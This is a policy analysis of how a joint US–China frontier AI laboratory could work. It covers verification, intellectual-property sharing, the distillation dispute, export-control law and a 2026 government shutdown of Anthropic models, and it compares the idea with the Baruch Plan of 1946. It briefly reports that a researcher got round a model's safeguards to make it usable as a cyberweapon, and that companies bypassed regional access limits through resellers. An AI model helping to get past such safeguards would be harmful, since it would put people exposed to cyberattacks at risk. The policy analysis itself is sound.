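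Neither arrangement needs perfect verification in this example. Three independent methods that each had a 20% chance of finding a secret project would together have a 49% chance, which would be enough to deter a member of the laboratory even if its project were certain to succeed. Real methods are less independent, since a government skilled at hiding chips from satellites will probably hide them from auditors too.

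The figures also assume that a country caught cheating returns to an even race. If it already had a better model, expulsion would hurt it less, and inspectors would need a better chance of catching it. Expulsion would be most effective if the laboratory kept its model's weights sealed, because an expelled member would lose the model at once and a secret project would have to start further back. But sealing the weights securely would require tamper-resistant chips that don't exist yet.

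## Who would own the technology

The partners in a joint laboratory would have to agree who owned the technology each brought and the models they built together. Research contracts usually divide intellectual property into background, which a partner owned before the project or develops outside it, and foreground, which the project creates. If a carmaker brings a patented battery to a joint project and the partners invent a better electrode for it, the battery is background and the electrode is foreground. The carmaker would normally keep its patent, let the others use it for the project, and share the rights to the electrode.

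Frontier AI fits this division badly because developers keep most of their valuable methods as trade secrets, often without writing them down. Under the founding agreement of ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, know-how counts as intellectual property only if it is documented. Similar ownership rules wouldn't cover an engineer's sense of why a training run is failing.

Fusion for Energy (2022), the EU agency that provides Europe's share of ITER, has its contractors declare their background, meaning the intellectual property they bring to a contract, and mark what is confidential. If an AI company declared its documented secrets this way, a rival could learn from even a list of headings which techniques were worth pursuing.

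New models also build on old ones. The laboratory might train an existing American model further, or use it to generate data and code for a new one. Nobody could trace which of the new model's abilities came from the old one. ITER's members co-own a joint creation when they can't separate its features, and a similar rule would probably make the whole new model jointly owned.

### Merging OpenAI and DeepSeek

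Goldstein and Salib propose merging OpenAI's and DeepSeek's talent, knowledge and intellectual property, but they don't discuss what the owners would receive. Each company would presumably contribute its researchers, model weights, training code, data and records of past experiments. DeepSeek already publishes the weights of its main models, so OpenAI would mostly gain DeepSeek's people and unpublished methods. Neither company could contribute rights it didn't hold, such as the right to share data that a publisher had licensed only for that company's own use.

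Equal ownership could be a bad deal for the more valuable company. If OpenAI were worth $800 billion, DeepSeek $100 billion and the merged laboratory $1.2 trillion, a half share would leave OpenAI's shareholders $200 billion worse off, even though the merger had created $300 billion of value. To break even, they would need two-thirds of the laboratory, or half plus a payment of $200 billion. China would in effect be buying American technology if it made that payment, while a payment by the United States would mean taxpayers compensating investors for sharing the technology with a rival.

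The partners could keep their votes equal and give OpenAI's shareholders extra non-voting shares. Goldstein and Salib's earlier idea of sharing profits equally through taxes would determine only how much each government received.

The United States and China have already tried one rule for selling joint inventions, at the Clean Energy Research Center they set up in 2009 to fund research on coal, vehicles and buildings. According to the center's *Researchers' Guide to Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer* (2016), co-owners could exploit a joint invention in their own country but had to agree on rights everywhere else. Under this rule, OpenAI and DeepSeek could each sell a jointly owned model at home but would have to negotiate over every other market. The rule suits batteries better than AI models, because if the Chinese side published a model's weights at home, Americans could download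 them for free. Each side would therefore need a veto over publication.

Ownership of improvements would be harder to settle. According to the guide, both countries' laws give an improvement to whoever makes it unless a contract says otherwise. If OpenAI's former engineers improved the joint model in a separate American project, the United States would keep the better version and parity would disappear. A contract could require each side to share its improvements, but the guide warns that such clauses can raise unfair-competition concerns in China and some other countries. A treaty could deal with the legal problem, but making either government share improvements it had made to a military version would be much harder.

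### Buying, licensing, contracting or compelling

A merger isn't the only way for a joint laboratory to get a company's technology. The table compares four others.

| Method | What the laboratory gets | What the owners get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the company | Weights, code, records and most of the staff | The purchase price | High cost, and staff can resign |
| License its technology | Whatever the company agrees to disclose | Fees or a share of revenue | The company can hold back its best methods |
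| Contract development to it | A finished model | Payment for the work | The know-how stays with the contractor |
| Compel it by law | Weights, code and documents | Compensation set by law | Staff may not cooperate |

Buying a company with Chinese roots would require Beijing's lasting approval. The AI start-up Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that China's planning agency nevertheless ordered Meta to undo the deal, as part of an effort to keep Chinese AI talent and intellectual property from American buyers. Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June 2026. The case doesn't rule out a merger, since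 Beijing might approve a laboratory that it partly controlled, but it would make investors wonder whether a completed deal could be reversed.

Licensing would leave companies independent. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes a laboratory owned by many countries, with at least $15 billion in initial funding. Companies would contribute staff and some of their intellectual property in return for a share of the laboratory's revenue. Member states and other customers would support that revenue with long-term purchase agreements. Companies would also get permanent access to the laboratory's technology and could keep selling their own products. The terms are attractive for a company that is falling behind, but a leading company could contribute its second-best methods, combine the laboratory's technology with its best ones, and overtake the laboratory.

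If the laboratory instead paid a company to build its models, the company wouldn't have to teach anyone how it built them. The laboratory could use terms like those in Fusion for Energy's contracts. Under one, the contractor keeps its background (the intellectual property it brings to the work) but grants a permanent, royalty-free licence to it, and anyone who later buys that background has to honour the contract. Another makes the contractor license any background that a replacement contractor would need to use the results. Such terms would protect American know-how better than a merger. But if the contractor were American, China would have a share in each model without learning to build the next one, which is unlikely to satisfy an equal partner.

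Existing US and Chinese powers to compel the sharing of technology mostly don't cover a private AI company's trade secrets. The Clean Energy Research Center's guide notes that the US government can force the owner of a federally funded invention to license it, though the guide reports no known case of this in about 30 years. China can let designated organisations use important patents that belong to state-owned bodies. New laws could make companies hand over weights and code, but the US Constitution would entitle American owners to compensation, and no law could make reluctant engineers teach their knowledge well.

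Because so much of the value is in people, hiring them might be cheaper than buying their employers. If 300 researchers were critical, paying each $50 million would cost $15 billion, a small fraction of OpenAI's value in the example above. Their old employers would probably sue over trade secrets, so the governments would have to protect the laboratory from those claims or settle them.

### What ITER's members have to share

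The United States and China belong to the ITER fusion project, together with the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. Each member owns what it invents for the project but must license it free of charge to the others for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them licences for commercial fusion, on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. If a member uses technology it patented outside the project in a part that the reactor needs, it must license that technology for publicly funded research too.

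The duties are much weaker for trade secrets. The ITER Organization gets a free licence to use secret know-how to build, run and repair the reactor, but the supplier need only make its "best efforts" to sell the other members a licence or the finished part. A company that makes magnets for ITER can therefore sell magnets to another member without explaining how it makes them. An AI company could similarly sell access to its model and keep its training methods secret. A country that had joined a laboratory to get parity would then be little better off than an ordinary customer.

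ITER's rules on leaving would also work badly for AI. Most members may give notice only after ten years, which is a very long commitment in AI, and they keep their licences when they leave. But if partners could leave sooner on the same terms, one could do so just after a breakthrough and keep full rights to use it.

*The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a database where members declare their inventions and record licences, but gives no count of the licences. ITER is therefore good evidence that Washington and Beijing can agree on ownership rules, but not that they will share valuable secrets under them. ITER was also an easier case than frontier AI, because commercial fusion was decades away and the members promised to use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes.

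### How much American companies shared with China

The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center is a better test, because its participants included companies with products to sell. Each research area had a technology management plan that set out who would own and license inventions, and both governments formally endorsed the plans. In an annual report, the center claimed that these plans let partners "bring forward their best ideas" with confidence.

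GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that American participants had shared background intellectual property with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects over five years.

The plans don't seem to have been the problem. Of the 12 participating organisations that GAO asked about intellectual property, 8 found their plan helpful and 9 thought the Department of Energy could do nothing more to reduce the risks. One American participant used its plan to persuade a Chinese company to accept a non-exclusive licence. But the plans didn't oblige anyone to license background intellectual property. Several of the seven companies in GAO's sample thought sharing it with any potential competitor was risky, and three had particular worries about China, such as whether its legal system would protect them.

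The programme still produced useful work. By the end of 2015 it had supported about 1,100 researchers and led to 26 patent applications and 15 products. American and Chinese vehicle researchers pooled battery-test data, which saved them months of testing without revealing how anyone made a better battery.

If sharing were voluntary, companies in a joint AI laboratory would probably follow the same pattern, contributing safety tests and evaluation data but keeping their training methods to themselves. The comparison isn't exact. The Department of Energy spent less than $600,000 per project on average, which gave participants little reason to risk a valuable secret, and some projects may not have needed any of their existing intellectual property. A frontier laboratory could pay far more, but its members' secrets would also be worth far more. Frontier models are already on sale, and a specialist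 in the Center's intellectual property group told GAO that sharing becomes riskier as technology gets closer to market.

### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of taking American AI technology without permission. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they allege that since at least late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have sent millions of requests to American models and trained their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The companies allegedly got round regional restrictions by buying access through a grey market of resellers, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique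 but call it the core of these companies' strategy.

The advisory gives outsiders little evidence to check, and some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), provides better public evidence that distillation is common in China. In one project, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to further train an Alibaba model.

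China's government defends distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called it a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official interviewed by Reuters, they called distillation a standard technique but were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

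Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

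The dispute would complicate a merger from the first day. DeepSeek would declare its models as background intellectual property, and OpenAI could reply that some of their abilities came from GPT models and demand a larger share of the laboratory. Even if the two companies settled, Anthropic and Google might claim that the joint model also contained work taken from their models. The partners would also need to decide whether Chinese and American companies could distil the joint model, since the laboratory might soon have to compete with the cheap imitations they produced.

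Distillation also gives the United States a reason to make a deal. If Chinese companies can already obtain much of an American model's ability for the price of subscriptions, the United States would give up less by licensing the model, and could get payment and enforceable limits in return. This argument is weaker if distillation explains only a small part of China's progress.

Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models for free. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on them. Chinese negotiators could fairly argue that their companies already give away what American companies sell. But published weights usually come without the training data and many of the methods, and a company can keep its next model private. If Chinese companies outside the joint laboratory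 kept publishing models nearly as good as the laboratory's, customers would have less reason to pay for the joint model, and shareholders on both sides would own something worth much less than they had expected.

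## What export-control law forbids

A contract settling who owned the laboratory's technology would not make sharing that technology legal. The main American obstacle is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. They can apply to conversations within the United States as well as to goods shipped abroad.

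Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything in the United States, everything of American origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology. Whether an item needs a licence depends on where it appears on the bureau's control list, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

Published information is exempt from export controls. So are the results of fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. These exemptions could cover a laboratory that published everything, as CERN does, but not one that kept its weights and training methods secret, because the controls apply again once researchers decide to withhold a result.

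### A day at the laboratory

Suppose the laboratory has sites in California and Shanghai. A Chinese engineer in California reads the code that will train the next model. A colleague copies the current model's weights to Shanghai. The laboratory ships advanced Nvidia chips to the Shanghai site, where an American is advising on a training run. The table shows how the rules would treat each event if the laboratory's work were purely civilian.

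| Event | Rule | Licence needed? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese engineer reads training code in California | Deemed export | Generally not for ordinary training code | Legal, unless Commerce imposes a requirement by letter |
| Weights go to Shanghai | Export by transmission, plus a 2025 control on closed weights | On paper, yes for the largest models, but Commerce doesn't enforce the control | Commerce would probably step in to stop it |
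| Chips go to Shanghai | Control-list entries for advanced chips | Yes | Refusal for the best chips, case-by-case review for some weaker ones |
| American advises in Shanghai | Limits on Americans' activities abroad | Not for civilian advice alone | Legal, unless the advice includes controlled technology |

US export-control law treats showing technology or source code to a "foreign person" in the United States, or explaining it aloud, as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A Chinese citizen with a green card isn't a foreign person under these rules, but an engineer who had come from Beijing for the project would be. Colleagues would need a licence to show that engineer anything they would need a licence to send to China.

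All four answers change if the laboratory also serves the Chinese state's security agencies. Anyone who knows that an item is meant even partly for Chinese military intelligence needs a licence, whether or not the item is on the control list, and the bureau's policy is to refuse by default. Americans also need a licence to provide services for that purpose. A laboratory built to give both governments the best model could hardly claim not to know how they would use it. Goldstein and Salib's plan could therefore be illegal from the start, even where a civilian laboratory would need no licence.

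Encrypting the weights would not make it legal to keep them in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't count sending encrypted technology abroad as an export, but this exemption excludes technology deliberately stored in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. An encrypted copy could be kept in Singapore without a licence as long as no third party had the means to decrypt it. Giving someone a decryption key while knowing that it will release the technology requires the same permission as giving them the technology itself. It is unclear how this would apply to one share of a split key.

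The chip rules are the firmest of the four. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the United States first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, to keep them from foreign military and intelligence services. A year later it began requiring licences for shipments anywhere in the world on behalf of companies headquartered in China. A laboratory based in Beijing could therefore not avoid this requirement by putting its data centre in a neutral country. In January 2026 the bureau agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, with a cap on volumes, but it kept the presumption of refusal for faster ones. An equal split of computing power would require far looser rules.

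The American adviser has more freedom. The regulations restrict what Americans do abroad mainly when the work involves weapons of mass destruction, missiles, military intelligence or advanced chipmaking in China. Advice on a civilian training run falls outside these categories, but the adviser would have to avoid explaining controlled technology. The choice of chips also matters. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American rules, because they had probably been made using American technology without a licence.

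### The rule on model weights

Closed model weights first became a controlled item under a rule issued in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send them to any country, including allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that every copy stored abroad raised the risk of theft, even in a friendly country with good export controls.

The control began at 10²⁶ training operations, about 33 times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, an exception let companies from the United States and certain allies export without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, or closed models weaker than the best downloadable one. A Chinese developer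 could therefore free closed American models from control by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

The rule applied even to weights produced by anyone in a foreign data centre using controlled chips, and to versions fine-tuned from them later. A joint laboratory that trained its model in Singapore on Nvidia chips, then made a Chinese version in Shanghai, would have needed American permission to move either model.

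Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would rescind it. Just Security quotes the administration as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The provision on weights trained abroad was still in the official text in August 2026, which supports Mayer Brown's description.

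In December 2026, the United States appears to have a written control on the weights of the largest closed models and a policy of not enforcing it. A joint laboratory would be unwise to rely on that policy, because Commerce could resume enforcement or impose a new requirement on the laboratory by letter, effective the same day, as it did with Anthropic.

### How Washington switched off two models

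By October 2026, the Trump administration had what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the rules, and Conner could not tell whether they stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A joint laboratory could not begin until that question was answered.

The system was voluntary at first. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a framework in which developers could show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the order stops short of formal licensing. The following week, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5. It had made Mythos 5 available to only a few customers because of the model's hacking ability.

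According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's side through David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the technique made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

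At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening.

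Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account, but the government's letter gave no details with which to contradict it.

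On 26 June Commerce relaxed the order to let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the remaining controls on both models.

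The legal basis was weak in places. According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on the military intelligence rule. That rule applies to China, Russia and certain other countries, but the letter restricted users from every foreign country. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts had little time to review it.

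Lawyers disagree most about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user sees only answers. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau could already regulate it.

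The government could reply that remote users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. This is a good argument about the text of the rule, but a court might consider that distilling an AI model may be much cheaper than reverse engineering ordinary software.

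Before June, a laboratory that kept its weights in the United States and let Beijing use the model remotely looked like the easiest design to make legal. The June order showed that Washington was willing to treat remote use as an export too. It also showed that the Commerce Department can stop a transfer alone and overnight. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that letters of this kind don't need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications normally receive (S&P Global, 2026).

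The 26 June letter is also the closest thing to a legal template for a joint laboratory, because it exempted named organisations and their foreign staff from the licence requirement in a single document. But those organisations were trusted American ones, many of which defended critical infrastructure. Exempting engineers chosen by the Chinese government would be a very different decision.

### Other American barriers

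The laboratory's financing would break a separate set of rules. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and from forming joint ventures with Chinese partners to develop such models. A new frontier model would almost certainly exceed that limit. DeepSeek-V3 fell below it but above the 10²³ operations at which investors have to notify the Treasury. Congress put outbound investment controls into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new rules. The Justice Department also restricts Chinese access to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, including access by employees.

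The Wolf Amendment, a short clause that Congress has included in annual spending laws since 2011, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically permits it. They can also proceed if they certify to Congress in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the work won't leak sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses.

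China was already outside the International Space Station partnership of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada. The amendment made it nearly impossible for China to join, because NASA could not plan missions or safety procedures with China's space agency. China built its own station, Tiangong, and completed it in 2022. A few exchanges still took place. In 2017 a Chinese university paid a private American company to fly an experiment to the International Space Station, and in 2023 NASA used the certification procedure to let American scientists apply for Chinese moon samples.

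The amendment does not cover the Commerce or Energy departments, so it would not itself ban a joint AI laboratory. But it would keep the president's science advisers out of bilateral talks about one unless they used the certification procedure or Congress made an exception.

The main agreement on scientific cooperation between the US and China does not cover frontier AI, so a joint project would need its own agreement. The two governments first signed it in 1979 and renewed it in December 2024 for five years, backdated to August. In the renewal, the American side narrowed it to basic research between government agencies, such as earthquake studies, and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. It also added protections for researchers and a way to end the agreement if China broke its terms.

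Some members of Congress want much broader restrictions. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban AI trade with China in both directions, American investment in Chinese AI, and AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. Under such a law, even the civilian adviser in Shanghai would be committing a crime. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

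### China's own restrictions

Beijing could also stop each exchange. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers goods, technology and services that affect national security. Like the American deemed-export rule, it can apply even when nothing crosses a border, because it covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreigners. A DeepSeek engineer could break Chinese law by explaining a controlled method to an American colleague in Shanghai.

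A separate Chinese catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added several kinds of AI, including speech technology and algorithms that recommend content, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer. To export a restricted technology, a company needs preliminary approval before serious negotiations and a licence after it signs the contract. The entries don't clearly cover all frontier-model weights or training methods, but the government can revise the catalogue. It also has other ways to stop a transfer, as the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus showed.

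China's data rules would affect what the laboratory could train on. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. Under rules from March 2024, it must also pass one to send personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Conversations with a popular Chinese chatbot would easily involve more than a million people. China's Data Security Law also requires organisations to get approval before giving foreign law-enforcement agencies data stored in China, which could obstruct an American investigation of a leak at the Shanghai site.

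People may be the hardest asset to move. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent held their passports. These reports describe instructions and company practice rather than a published law, so outsiders can't tell how many people are affected. A partnership would need Beijing to let its researchers go, but would not need it to repeal a statute.

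### Who could lift the barriers

The partners would probably need several kinds of permission, because a licence for chips would not legalise the investment and a treaty would not by itself change every domestic rule.

| Instrument | Who controls it | What it could permit | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licence | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy reviewing | Particular transfers to named people and organisations | Commerce can suspend or revoke it without notice |
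| Change to the export regulations | Commerce | A whole class of transfers, such as everything between the laboratory's sites | A new regulation, or a letter to the laboratory |
| National-interest exemption for investment | Treasury | A joint venture that the investment rules would ban | A later administration could refuse exemptions for new investment |
| Wolf Amendment certification | NASA or the White House science office, after consulting the FBI | One bilateral activity | Congress can tighten the conditions each year |
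| US statute | Congress and the president | An exemption from all the American rules at once | Another statute |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | A binding promise to China | In practice, the president can probably withdraw alone |
| Chinese export approval | China's Commerce Ministry and other authorities | Technology transfers from China | The government can change the conditions or withdraw its approval |

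A licence is the quickest route but the least secure. Export licences usually last four years. In that time a laboratory would have to build data centres and train several generations of models, and a single official could halt the work. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would bind both this administration and the next. A law allowing a joint laboratory would have to limit Commerce's power to send letters, or Commerce could use them to prohibit what Congress had allowed.

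Congress has made exceptions for a rival before. A 2000 law on weapons proliferation restricted American payments to Russia for the space station. In 2005 Congress amended it so that NASA could pay for seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft, and later extended the exception several times. The space shuttle was due to retire, and NASA would have had no other way to send crews. A similar exception for a joint AI laboratory would be much harder to justify while American companies could build frontier models without China.

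A treaty is in some ways weaker than a statute. Within the United States, Congress can override it by passing a later law, and it might need a statute to take effect at all. Congress would also control US funding. In December 2007, about a year after the United States signed the ITER agreement, Congress provided only $10.7 million of the $160 million that the administration had requested for the project, even though the agreement remained in force.

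China would worry that Washington could cut off its chips or remote access after Chinese engineers had already shared their methods. The United States would worry about losing control of the model weights, because revoking a licence wouldn't recover a copy already in China. Congress could ease China's worry by making the permission hard to cancel, but that would make the American one worse.

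## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. The authority would have included the Soviet Union, America's main rival. The United States promised to give up its own bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union turned the offer down. Some people now want a similar plan for AI, while others treat the failure as a warning.

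### Why the planners gave up on inspection alone

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee to prepare the American position, and the committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company, chaired the consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, had the most influence on their plan, now known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

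The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system and concluded that none would be enough. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that power and bomb programmes use mostly the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended to do with its uranium. They cited an estimate that one type of uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. They argued that able scientists wouldn't want such dreary police work, and that inspectors who did no research would fall behind and be unable to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

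The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own the uranium and thorium mines, run the separation plants and the large reactors, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running certain power stations. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's plants, because the safer reactors would need fuel that only the dangerous ones could make.

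International ownership would also make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could legally mine uranium, anyone else who mined it would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for.

The Authority would have no army to protect its plants from the countries that hosted them. Barnard and colleagues wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that no government could gain an advantage over the others by seizing those on its territory. Equal partners in an AI laboratory would rely on the same principle if they put half the machines in each country.

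### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan.

In his speech to the commission on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could normally veto any punishment. Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters, because there might be no time to argue. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

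Baruch also said the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of its stock and share all its know-how only after an adequate system of control was in operation. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had left the timing open.

The schedule that critics blamed on Baruch otherwise came from the earlier report. Both plans would start with a worldwide survey of uranium and transfer control in stages. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) ends by assuring Americans that they would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any point during the transition.

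Sharing know-how was harder to schedule than giving up plants or bombs, because the United States would have to reveal some know-how just to explain the proposal. Acheson's committee estimated that these first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years.

### The Soviet reply and the sequencing problem

The Soviet delegate, Gromyko (1946), answered on 19 June with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, which reversed the Baruch Plan's order by banning atomic weapons first. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws. Two UN committees would handle compliance and the exchange of information, but they would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union kept its veto.

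Soviet officials objected to international ownership as well as to the schedule. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that an authority with unlimited control would interfere without limit in a country's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. Most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, and a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any such authority to be American in practice.

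Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, criticised the schedule. He thought the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the United States didn't know how far Soviet research had got, or how much uranium and thorium the Soviets had. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would have to reveal both at once, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could stop partway through and lose little.

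Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. If Baruch's plan had collapsed after its first step, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have learned where the Soviet uranium was. Gromyko's plan would have left the United States without its bombs at that point, though with the plants and experts to make more, while the Soviet programme continued unseen.

The Soviet Union had good reason to fear a survey. American planners in the late 1940s knew so little about Soviet sites that they struggled to choose targets for an air attack, and inspectors would have provided some of the missing information. Some prominent people in the United States and Britain openly favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot suggested giving Moscow a choice between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its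 atomic plants bombed.

The Soviet government softened its position on inspection slightly. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned it that it seemed to oppose any form of verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes telegrams from the next month in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international inspection. Stalin agreed. But the inspectors would have belonged to the Security Council system, so the concession did little to meet Baruch's objection to the veto.

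At the end of December, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko had again asked for an early ban on atomic weapons, but the commission said in its report that any ban belonged in a treaty covering the whole system of control. The vote settled little because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a news dispatch on the decision.

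Both countries continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949. The United States had about seven bombs in January 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948.

### Whether the offer was sincere

Historians disagree about how seriously to take the American offer. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a book by Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed the plan as obvious propaganda. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* calls the proposal an early, serious attempt at control.

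Part of the disagreement comes from treating the American government as if it held a single view. The consultants who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report seem to have believed that their plan could work. Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. In Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement, by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope it had of reaching an agreement, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda purposes.

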